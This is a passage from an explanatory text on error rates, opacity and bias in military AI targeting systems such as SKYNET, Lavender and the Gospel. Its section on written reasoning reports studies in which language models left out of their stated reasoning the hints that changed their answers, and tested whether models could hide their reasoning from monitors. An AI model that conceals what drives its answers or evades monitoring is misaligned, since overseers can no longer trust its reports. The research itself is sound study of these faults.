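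Abstention means that the system gives no label when its confidence is too low. It can remove many errors if wrong labels tend to have low confidence, as model C's figures show. But if the program in Simpson's test stated 90% confidence for every label, a rule that withheld labels below 80% would have withheld none of them. An enemy could also make everything look strange, so that the system abstains constantly and its users lower the threshold or switch the rule off.

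A force can also limit the tasks it uses a system for. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, the general in charge of the service's battle-network programmes, favours narrow tasks in which operators already have a good idea of what the answer should look like. This is sensible, but software helps least on those tasks, and he gives no data on how many errors operators catch.

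Monitoring after fielding can detect a collapse in accuracy with few checks. Suppose a classifier had a 5% error rate in tests, and each week analysts establish the right answer for 20 of its labels, chosen at random. They raise an alarm if at least four are wrong. If the error rate is still 5%, they raise a false alarm in under 2% of weeks. If it has risen to 50%, they have a more than 99% chance of catching it in the first week. If it has risen only to 10%, they miss it in about 87% of weeks. A force could have detected drops as large as Maven's within days, provided it knew the right answers.

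It is hard to find out whether a system's classifications in the field were correct. A Ukrainian software maker told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that strikes could not always be confirmed visually, because the best targets are in areas of heavy jamming. Analysts also tend to examine what a force has struck much more than what the classifier passed over, so misses go uncounted. Software can track changes in the images without knowing which classifications were correct. A sudden change in brightness or in the number of detections is a useful warning that the test figures may no longer apply, but the force can't measure the new error rate without finding out what was actually at the locations the system classified.

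## From an error rate to people wrongly targeted

Before a force acts on a target list, it needs to know the false discovery share, which is the share of listed items that are not targets. This depends on the miss rate, the false alarm rate and how common real targets are among everything the system examines. When real targets are rare, a system that is right 95% of the time can produce a list of mostly non-targets.

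### How a 95% accurate system produces a bad list

Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 vehicles and buildings, of which 100 are military. It detects 90% of the military objects, so it marks 90 and misses 10. Its false alarm rate is 5%, so it also marks 495 of the 9,900 civilian objects. Of the 585 objects it marks, about 85% are civilian.

The classifier is still right about 9,495 of the 10,000 objects, or about 95%. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from the 9,405 civilian objects it correctly left off the list. A program that never marked anything would be 99% accurate, because 9,900 of the objects are civilian.

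To write this as a formula, let π be the share of examined objects that are real targets, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The correct marks make up π(1 − m) of all objects and the wrong marks make up (1 − π)f, so

false discovery share = (1 − π)f / ((1 − π)f + π(1 − m)).

The table keeps the miss rate at 10% and the false alarm rate at 5%, and changes only the number of military objects.

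| Military objects among 10,000 | Correct marks | Wrong marks | False discovery share | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 5% | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 33% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 85% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 98% | 95.0% |

As military objects become rarer, the classifier's overall accuracy rises slightly, but a much smaller share of the objects it marks as military are military. A developer who tests it on a collection that is half military can truthfully report that 95% of the objects it marks are military. If a force then uses it where 1 object in 100 is military, that share falls to about 15%. The drop occurs even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in the test, so it is separate from any errors caused by snow, camouflage or a new camera angle.

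To reduce the false discovery share to 10% in the case with 100 military objects, the classifier could make only 10 false alarms among 9,900 civilian objects, or about 1 in 1,000. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that it meets this limit.

A force can also search where real targets are more common. If a patrol reports a convoy in a valley, and the classifier examines only 200 objects there, 50 of them military, it will mark 45 of the military objects and 7 or 8 of the civilian ones. About 14% of the marked objects will be civilian, even though the model has not improved.

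The formula applies to human decisions too, so a soldier with the same miss and false alarm rates would produce the same list. But software can examine every vehicle in a province or every phone in a country, which no staff of analysts could do. Software therefore makes possible the broad searches in which real targets are rarest.

### SKYNET and 55 million phones

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US, tried a search of this kind in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's internal slides on the programme, dated 5 June 2012. Analysts wanted to find al-Qaeda couriers from phone metadata, which records when and where people use their phones but not what they say. They computed up to 80 measurements for each phone, such as the number of calls it received per day, and scored about 55 million "selectors", or phone identities,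 that had appeared in Pakistan and not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

SKYNET used a random forest, not a neural network. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random part of the data. Its parameters are the questions in the trees and the cut-off values for the answers. It is still a learned decision system, and the formula for the false discovery share is the same for any type of model.

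The analysts had only seven known courier phones. They held out one at a time, trained the model to distinguish the others from a random sample of Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the one they had held out. They assumed that none of the 100,000 random phones belonged to a courier. With the threshold set so that the model missed half the couriers, its false alarm rate was 0.18%. The rate fell to 0.008% when the analysts added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". An earlier method, which compared each phone with the average of the known couriers, had a false alarm rate of 20% at best.

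The next table applies these rates to all 55 million phones. The last column shows how many courier phones there would have to be for half of the flags to be correct, given that the system misses half of all courier phones.

| Method | False alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Courier phones needed for a list that is half right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the average courier | 20% | 11 million | 22 million |
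| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 198,000 |
| Random forest, with added numbers | 0.008% | 4,400 | 8,800 |

The slides don't include an estimate of how many couriers there were. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the best version would find 50 of them and wrongly flag 4,400 others, so 99% of the list would be wrong. With 1,000 courier phones, 90% of the list would be wrong. Some people use several phones, so the 4,400 phones might belong to fewer than 4,400 people.

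The estimates are also uncertain because the test was small. A rate of 0.008% means eight false alarms among 100,000 phones. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms among 55 million phones. With only seven known couriers, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and the test would not have included couriers who behaved unlike those seven. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told SC Magazine (*Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*) that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate.

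Some evidence suggests that the ranking worked better than chance. The NSA already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones under surveillance, while a random 500 would have contained fewer than one such phone on average. The analysts wrote that this was "leading us to believe that we're on the right track". But surveillance of a phone does not prove that its owner is a courier, and the result does not show who owned the other 479.

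Among phones that had been carried to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. A reporter who travels to meet militants may move and use his phone much like a courier, so a model trained on movement and call patterns will tend to repeat this kind of mistake.

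Nobody has publicly shown that SKYNET's output led to a strike. The slides describe preliminary results and do not mention strikes. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) relayed a report that thousands of Pakistanis may have been mislabelled. That is consistent with the 4,400 phones that the best version would have wrongly flagged at one threshold, but it does not show that anyone was attacked as a result. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he would expect human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". The agency could also have looked only at the few hundred highest scores.

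### What Lavender's reported 10% means

The best-known error figure for a system that ranks people as possible targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, which they also shared with The Guardian. According to the officers, the system, called Lavender, at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the army had approved its wide use after a check of a sample from the list found that 90% of the entries were correct.

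The checkers reportedly started with names on the list and counted how many were wrong. The 10% they found is therefore a false discovery share, not a false alarm rate, and can be multiplied by the length of the list. It implies that about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong on the list.

Confusing the two rates would greatly change the result. Suppose Lavender scored 500,000 men who had no link to either group. A false alarm rate of 10% would have put 50,000 of them on the list, more than the whole list contained. If 3,700 of the men on the list were there by mistake, the false alarm rate would be 0.74%. An official could then truthfully say that the system was wrong about fewer than 1 in 100 unconnected men, or that it was wrong about 1 in 10 men on the list.

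The figure of 3,700 is rough. If the army checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true share could be from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,500 to 5,200 men. If the checkers consulted the same intercepted calls and surveillance data that the software used, they could have confirmed some of its mistakes. A link to an armed group is a looser standard than the legal test for attacking someone, so someone correctly listed might still not be a lawful target.

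The share of wrong names also applies only to the list that was sampled. Suppose 10% of the first 20,000 names are wrong, and the army then lowers the threshold to add 17,000 men with weaker scores, 30% of whom are wrongly listed. The longer list contains 7,100 errors, or 19%, even though the model is the same.

The Israeli military rejects the description behind these calculations and denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It says the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Analysts who do this well will catch many of the wrong entries. The officers described much less checking, in some cases about 20 seconds per target.

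The number of men wrongly listed also differs from the number of people wrongly killed. Israel did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. But sources told the same journalists that the army typically attacked low-ranking men with unguided bombs that destroyed their homes and killed everyone inside. An attack on one listed man could therefore kill his whole family, whether or not he was listed correctly.

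### More nominations and shared faults

If the error rate stays the same, the number of errors rises in proportion to the number of targets nominated. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the division using the Gospel generated 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, and that Israel attacked half of them. He said the military had previously produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. No error rate for the Gospel is publicly known, but suppose that 10% of nominations were wrong both before the war and during it. The military would have gone from five wrong nominations a year to ten a day, and would have attacked five of those ten.

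Kochavi had reason to present the new division as productive, and another account gives a lower figure. It attributes to the Gospel about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war. At the same assumed error rate, 20 of those strikes would have hit the wrong target in less than two weeks, four times as many errors as analysts had previously made in a year.

More accurate software may not make up for an increase in the number of targets nominated. A force that halves the share of its nominations that are wrong but nominates 100 times as many targets makes 50 times as many errors. It also finds many more real targets, which may have great military value, but this does not help the people it attacks by mistake.

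Errors can also be correlated, meaning that one wrong answer makes others more likely. Suppose a system nominates targets in batches of 1,000, and each nomination has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 95% of batches will contain between 80 and 120 errors. At the opposite extreme, a shared fault makes every nomination wrong in 10% of batches and none wrong in the rest. The average is 100 errors per batch in both cases, but with the shared fault a commander may see nine perfect batches in a row and then approve 1,000 wrong targets.

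Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Marta Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a paper on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), notes that targeting software can assume, for example, that someone who regularly changes his phone number and shows certain other signs is a combatant. But people in a war may change numbers because they have lost a phone or now share one. If a model gives this sign too much weight, it will tend to misjudge such people whichever unit is using it.

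Shared faults also weaken double-checking. If two analysts each wrongly accept 10% of civilians as targets and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same civilian only 1% of the time. Two identical copies of a model with the same error rate, given the same case, will both accept a civilian 10% of the time, so their agreement adds no evidence. Two different models are better, but they may share many mistakes if developers trained them on the same labels.

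People's mistakes are not fully independent either. A whole squadron can rely on the same outdated map, and soldiers from one unit may share a prejudice or believe the same false rumour. Their errors are still likely to vary more than those of identical copies of a program, because people have different experiences and notice different things. However, once someone finds a fault in the software, developers can change every copy at once.

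### The argument that a machine need only err less than people

Soldiers also attack the wrong people, so a system with a known error rate might still be an improvement. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller defended autonomous weapons partly for this reason in a 2023 article. According to Bo, Heller argues that human judgement is impaired by cognitive biases, such as trusting too readily or clinging to a first impression, and by negative emotions and the constraints of the situation. Machines lack these weaknesses, so Heller expects them to misidentify fewer targets. If he is right, banning autonomous weapons because they make mistakes would leave targeting to people, who make more mistakes.

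Bo replies that human and machine errors cannot be cleanly separated. People choose and label the training data and decide which features the model uses, so their biases can enter the software. The software then influences what officers notice and approve. Suppose a labeller marks farm lorries as military, the model learns the mistake, and an officer with little time accepts a nomination displayed with 90% confidence. If the strike hits a farmer, it would be arbitrary to count this as only a human error or only a machine error. Bo borrows the term "forced error" from the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik for a person's mistake that the rest of the system made inevitable.

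Most armed forces plan to combine people and software, as Bo points out, so comparing a machine alone with a soldier alone has limited relevance to what they will do. She adds that states have not agreed on how much error is tolerable. It is unclear whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate.

She also objects that obeying the law takes more than recognising objects. Many states acknowledge that it is hard to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting. A comparison based on tanks would leave out these cases, where software may be at its weakest. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, is more optimistic, arguing that the law requires soldiers to express surrender clearly and that machines can recognise signals such as raised hands. His example is a group of South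 Korean defence systems said to recognise several signs of surrender, but such claims are weaker evidence than a published test.

Bo is right that nobody can neatly divide the blame for each error between the officer and the model, but investigators could still compare the number of people wrongly attacked by units with the software and by units without it. Heller's claim would then be about these two ways of fighting rather than about a machine and a person.

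Nathan Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that we should compare the reliability of people using autonomous weapons with that of people using traditional ones, rather than compare a machine directly with a person. Even a rifle has no single reliability score, because it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. An autonomous weapon's reliability likewise depends on the place, the mission and the crew. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source may work as designed and still hit a civilian radar if someone launches it where civilian radars are operating.

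In the 2026 article, Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside the building. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would recognise the soldiers' uniforms but would also be expected to shoot three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the attacker must normally choose the drone, since it is expected to kill fewer civilians.

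This drone is a terrible classifier. If it shoots four of eight civilians, its false alarm rate is 50%, yet it kills half as many civilians as the bomb would. The harm from that error rate depends on who is present. With 40 soldiers in the building, four of the drone's 44 victims are civilians, or 9%. If the force sent the same drone into a street with four soldiers and 400 civilians, it would shoot 200 civilians at the same error rate. Wood's test is whether the weapon's behaviour is predictable enough for a particular mission, and he doesn't claim that such a weapon is acceptable everywhere. A force can apply his test only if it has a good estimate of the error rate for that mission.

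His conclusion also depends on what the force would otherwise do. The drone saves lives if the force would have dropped the bomb, but it adds three to five civilian deaths if the force would have called off the attack or waited until the cleaners and secretaries had gone home. His test also considers one attack at a time, so it does not account for changes in the number of attacks. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths per attack but is so cheap and convenient that the force attacks ten times as often, five times as many civilians die.

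### Data for a fair comparison

To test whether software reduces wrongful attacks, investigators would need records from similar missions with and without it. For each mission, they would need to know how many people or objects the force considered, nominated and attacked. They would then have to establish what each of these really was, using the same standard whether or not the mission used the software. They would also need the total number of attacks, to find out whether the software changed how often the force struck. If commanders used the software mainly for easy targets, the comparison would overstate its benefit, so it would be best to assign missions at random, or at least to match them carefully.

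The comparison would also have to cover many strikes. If units without the software hit the wrong target in 10% of strikes and units with it did so in 5%, investigators would need about 430 strikes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would have to find out whom each strike hit. Detecting rarer errors or smaller differences would take many more strikes.

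Forces may not keep the records needed to estimate false alarm rates. A 2021 assessment by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, cited by Bo, found that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts' decisions that something was not a target had been discarded. Those decisions are useful for training, and without them a force also has little basis for estimating the false alarm rate of the system or of its analysts. The institute's vice president hoped that the army had since corrected this.

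Bo writes that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and that much about military AI is secret. Armed forces may hold unpublished figures. The comparison of soldiers with Maven at identifying tanks measured only recognition and did not include soldiers using Maven. Wood says the casualty figures in his example are illustrative. These works contain no published comparison of targeting errors that supports either Heller's expectation that machines will err less or the opposite claim.

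Exercises could supply part of the evidence without anyone being killed. Organisers can place actors and vehicles on a range, randomly assign units to work with or without the software, and record every simulated strike. But the organisers would decide how many of the people on the range were civilians. If they made half of them soldiers, civilians would make up a far smaller share of the target lists than in a city where soldiers are rare, whether or not a unit used the software.

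## Why the parameters do not explain an output, and what that hides about bias

An engineer can read every parameter of a neural network and recompute any of its outputs, yet be unable to explain why it marked one man as a fighter and not another. This lack of an explanation that people can use is called opacity. It makes some faults hard to notice, including bias, which means errors that systematically affect some groups, objects or places more than others.

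### Why no parameter stands for a reason

The two-input network that illustrated formal proofs calculates the score

y = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) − max(0, x1 + x2)

and labels the input "target" if the score is negative. Someone reading the parameters might think that the 2 records a fact about the world, perhaps that the difference between the inputs matters twice as much as their sum. But another network has different parameters and gives the same score for every input:

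y = max(0, 2·x1 − 2·x2) − max(0, x1 + x2).

A single parameter means little on its own, because its effect depends on the parameters around it. In some networks, for example, a factor of 2 can be moved from one layer to another without changing the output.

A person can still follow this network because it has only six parameters, but an image classifier may have ten million. A complete explanation of why a photograph scored 0.93 would list every multiplication and addition behind the score, and nobody could use such a list. Training does not supply a shorter explanation, because it rewards only correct labels and does not force any one number to correspond to "carries a weapon".

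In 2016 Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, separated this kind of opacity from two others, secrecy and a lack of technical skill. Each has its own remedy. The owner can end secrecy by disclosing the model and its training data. Some government officials told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that they would never buy a system whose training data they could not see, but SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (August 2025) says it is unclear whether other states take the same view. If officers have full access but lack the skill to use it, a force can train them or hire specialists.

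Neither remedy removes the opacity that comes from the model's structure, and this opacity affects the developers too. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that large networks are opaque in practice because they have too many connections for anyone to examine. They argue that these networks are often opaque in principle as well, because training produces part of the program without anyone knowing what that part means. They also point out that developers may replace a model within weeks, before anyone could finish reviewing it. "In principle" may be too strong, since researchers have traced some of the workings of large models, but nobody can yet do this routinely for a whole network.

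### Right answers from the wrong cue

A model can pass its tests by using something other than the object it is supposed to recognise. One of the best-documented cases involves MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. American military researchers released it in the late 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which maps the ground by day or night and through cloud. Networks now identify the vehicle type correctly about 99% of the time.

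In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how much of that score depends on the vehicle by training separate networks on whole images, on images with the vehicle blanked out and on images of the vehicle alone. Shaya repeated this with ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset covering 40 civilian vehicle models. The table gives the share of test images that each network labelled correctly.

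| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Vehicle alone | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 74.9% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

A network could still identify the vehicle type in three out of four MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out. A larger blank square, which left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, lowered the score slightly, to 73.3%. The ground looks much the same in the training and test images of a given vehicle type, so the network can identify the type from the ground alone.

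The first two rows show that a network can score well from the background alone, but not that the network trained on whole images relied on it. The last row is better evidence that it did. In new scenes, that network did 8 percentage points worse than the one trained only on vehicles, so the background was misleading it. An earlier experiment that Shaya cites tested a trained classifier directly. Removing the background cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as hiding the vehicle did, although some of that drop may have occurred because partly blank images are strange.

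Two models can also have the same score but different weaknesses, which a buyer comparing only the headline figures would miss. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, and the other network both scored 99.1% on MSTAR. When the vehicle was blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and the other network scored 73.3%.

These are research collections, and no public evidence shows that a fielded radar has the same fault. But the case illustrates how opacity can hide a false cue. Researchers found this one by covering parts of the image, not by reading parameters, and they covered the background because they already suspected it. Other researchers had warned about MSTAR's backgrounds in 2004.

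### Highlighting influential pixels

A saliency map colours the pixels that most affected a label. A simple version measures how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Near the input (1, 0), the two-input network's score simplifies to x1 − 3·x2, so a small change in x2 has three times the effect of an equal change in x1. The map would correctly highlight x2 as the input to which the score is most sensitive, even though x2 is zero there and the whole score of 1 comes from x1.

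Researchers have used such maps to find faults in networks. Heiligers and Huizing, whose work Shaya summarises, applied a saliency method to a network that was 97.6% accurate on MSTAR and found that the network relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types.

Another method, the Shapley value, divides the credit for a result among the parts of the input. With two parts, it averages what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second. In the MSTAR row of the table, the background adds 64.9 percentage points over guessing if it comes first, but only 0.6 if the vehicle is already visible. The background's average is about 33 points and the vehicle's is about 56, so the background gets more than a third of the credit even though removing it lowers accuracy by less than a point. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) used Shapley values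 on MSTAR networks and found that training had fitted them to the background. This fault normally stays hidden because the test images share those backgrounds.

Other maps have failed basic tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that explains what the network learned should then change completely. Some methods passed, but others, such as guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same map. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which looks convincing because people expect the object to matter.

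A map can also show which part of an image a network's output is sensitive to without showing what the network responded to there. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Two maps of the same photograph of a dog are nearly identical, but one is supposed to explain the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. A soldier who saw a man's hands highlighted would not know whether the network had responded to a rifle, a spade or the colour of the gloves.

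The most serious limit of explanation methods for a military user is that they may fail to reveal cues that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues and checked whether explanations would reveal them. The methods they tested did poorly when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

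### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin proposes building models simple enough to need no separate explanation. One of her examples predicts whether a person in the American justice system will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. This model is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that can use more than 130 pieces of information.

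Anyone can see that the rule counts being a young man against a person, and can object to it. A larger model might do the same through many small effects that no reader would notice. Readability depends on size. A person could read every question in SKYNET's decision trees, but the program combined the votes of many trees, which made its overall decision harder to follow.

The method suits tables of facts much better than pictures, because a readable rule needs inputs that already mean something, such as age. For images, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) proposed a compromise in which the network first estimates features that people have named, then calculates the label from those estimates alone. A military version might output "rifle 0.9, uniform 0.2", and an analyst could check the picture and see that the object was a mop. In tests on bird photographs and knee X-rays, such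 models were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. However, developers have to label every feature in the training images, and the step from pixels to "rifle 0.9" is as opaque as before. Later work found that some of these models based their feature estimates on the wrong parts of the image.

### Tracing features inside a network

Researchers have also tried to find meaningful parts in networks that nobody designed to be readable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model. The second network used up to 30 million features, many of which each respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers then traced how active features affected one another and the output.

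When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features related to Texas became active before the model answered Austin. The researchers then replaced those features with ones related to California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effect they had predicted.

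But the method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only a fraction of the calculation. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours. Features may also be less useful than they look. A Google DeepMind team reported in 2025 that detectors that used such features to spot harmful requests did worse than simpler detectors that used the network's raw internal numbers, and the team moved effort away from this research. The technique may help a laboratory investigate one suspicious output, but it is far too slow and incomplete for checking hundreds of nominations a day.

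### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out steps of reasoning before they answer. These steps are themselves an output, and the model may have reached its answer in another way, even though they look like the explanation that other networks lack. When Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but the traced features showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

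Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's written reasoning omits what changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. They also trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It followed the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

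The same thing could happen in a targeting brief. Suppose an officer asks a model whether a building is a command post and adds that the commander believes it is. The commander's opinion might change the model's answer from no to yes, but the brief would cite only the aerials and parked vehicles, so nobody reading it could tell.

Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot solve the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks hard enough to need written intermediate steps. The models could not hide what they were doing from a monitor without substantial help. A long calculation about fuel and flight times may therefore be a useful record of how the model got its result. A short judgement that a man looks hostile needs no written steps, so the reasons given for it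 deserve less trust. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and newer models may leave out more or less of their reasoning.

### How bias gets into a model

SIPRI defines bias in military AI as a systemic, unfair and unintended inclination for or against groups of people. It says this bias can harm civilians by causing a system to label them as targets or fail to register their presence.

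Bias can begin with the data developers collect. A detector trained without pictures of people in wheelchairs may not detect them, and this failure can affect more people in war. SIPRI cites estimates that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict.

Adding data for some groups can increase errors on others. In one of Shaya's experiments, networks correctly recognised 22.4% of vehicles seen from an angle 45 degrees away from any in their training images. When most vehicle types did have training images from the new angle, accuracy on the few types without them fell to 9.0%, and the networks gave most images of those types the labels of better-covered types. If a force added overhead pictures of enemy vehicles but none of local farm lorries, its system might label more lorries as enemy vehicles.

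Labels reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote them. SIPRI (2024) gives the example of treating men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets. If analysts applied that assumption when they labelled both the training and the test data, the model will learn it, and the resulting errors will count as correct in testing.

Developers often cannot measure what they want to know, so they use a proxy, a measurable sign that stands in for it. For example, phone records do not show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so developers might treat a prepaid SIM card as a sign of membership. SIPRI points out that prepaid phones may be common among civilians, and that men may carry weapons in a group because they are hunting or celebrating. Software trained on other people's behaviour may classify a person with a hearing impairment as defiant when they do not respond to a shouted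 order. Deleting age and sex from the data does not solve this, because a model can often infer them from dress, movement or calls.

Proxies can also leave people out of an estimate of civilian harm. DCAF (2026), a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, warns that demographic proxies and incomplete data may affect such estimates. Suppose software counts active phones and assumes that 80% of people carry one. In a street of 200 people where 80% do, it finds 160 phones and correctly estimates 200 people. In a poorer street of 200 where only 20% do, it finds 40 phones and estimates 50 people. A commander weighing an attack there would be using an estimate that omits 150 people.

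A single threshold can also affect groups differently. Suppose 2% of civilians in a town score above 0.8, but 10% of civilians in a hill district do, because many of them carry hunting rifles. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 might cut those shares to 0.5% and 6%. Both groups would face fewer false alarms, but a hill civilian would now be twelve times as likely as a town civilian to be wrongly flagged, up from five times.

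Bias can also develop after a system enters service. If software learns from which recommendations its users accept, it may reproduce one officer's prejudices. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that bias takes more complex and subtle forms than policy debates usually suggest.

### An average that hides a group

Suppose a classifier makes 300 errors on 10,000 test images, an error rate of 3%. The test set includes 200 images of people in one kind of local dress, and the classifier gets 60 of these wrong, an error rate of 30%.

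| | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in local dress | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 240 | 2.4% |
| All images | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

The group makes up 2% of the images but accounts for 20% of the errors. If the classifier were as accurate on this group as on everyone else, the overall error rate would fall only from 3% to about 2.4%, a change that would not look alarming in a report. An update could lower the overall rate while raising the group's. For example, with 210 errors on everyone else and 70 on the group, the overall rate would drop to 2.8% and the group's would rise to 35%.

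Testers can find the problem without access to the parameters, but only if someone has recorded who was wearing local dress. Without that record, the 60 errors are mixed in with the other 240. A tester who looks through the mistakes might notice a pattern, though a pattern in clothing is easier to notice than one in income or speech impairment.

The testers also need enough cases from the group. With 200 images and 60 errors, the group's true error rate is probably between 24% and 37%. With only ten images, the testers could learn almost nothing from a single error. A group with a true error rate of 30% would have a 15% chance of producing no more than one error, and a group with the ordinary rate of 2.4% would have about a 22% chance of producing at least one.

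Testers who try to check every possible group soon run out of data. Dividing the 10,000 images by two sexes, four age ranges, five kinds of dress and five districts gives 200 combinations with an average of 50 images each. If testers checked each combination for an unusually high error rate, using the common 5% significance level, they would flag about ten combinations by chance. They would need new images to find out which of the flagged combinations really had high error rates.

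However, SIPRI notes that collecting data representative of a local population may require more surveillance of that population. The people a force most needs to photograph to avoid misjudging them may have good reasons to object.

### What is known about bias in military systems

Most measurements of this bias come from civilian products. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that judged a person's sex from a photograph. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament, each labelled for skin type. Across the three programs, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Nobody could have calculated that gap without the skin-type labels. The companies later released versions with much smaller gaps, so measuring a bias can lead companies to reduce it.

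Face matching is closer to military use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. The gaps varied widely between algorithms, and for some they were very small. These figures are old and do not apply to any specific product an army uses today.

There is much less evidence about bias in military systems. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), observed that evidence of bias was easy to find in civilian AI but that military uses had been studied less. SIPRI's 2025 report drew on published work, interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It contains no measured error rates for different groups of people in a military system, and no armed force appears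 to have published any. The existing military evidence concerns objects and places, such as Maven's lower accuracy in snow.

Forces may never have run the necessary tests, or may keep the results secret, so this gap does not show that military systems are unbiased. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it. *Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), a UNIDIR report on a 2025 conference, separates tests of whether a system performs as claimed, copes with unfamiliar inputs and resists attack. A classifier could pass all three on average and still fail one group, so testers would have to break down the results of each test by group.

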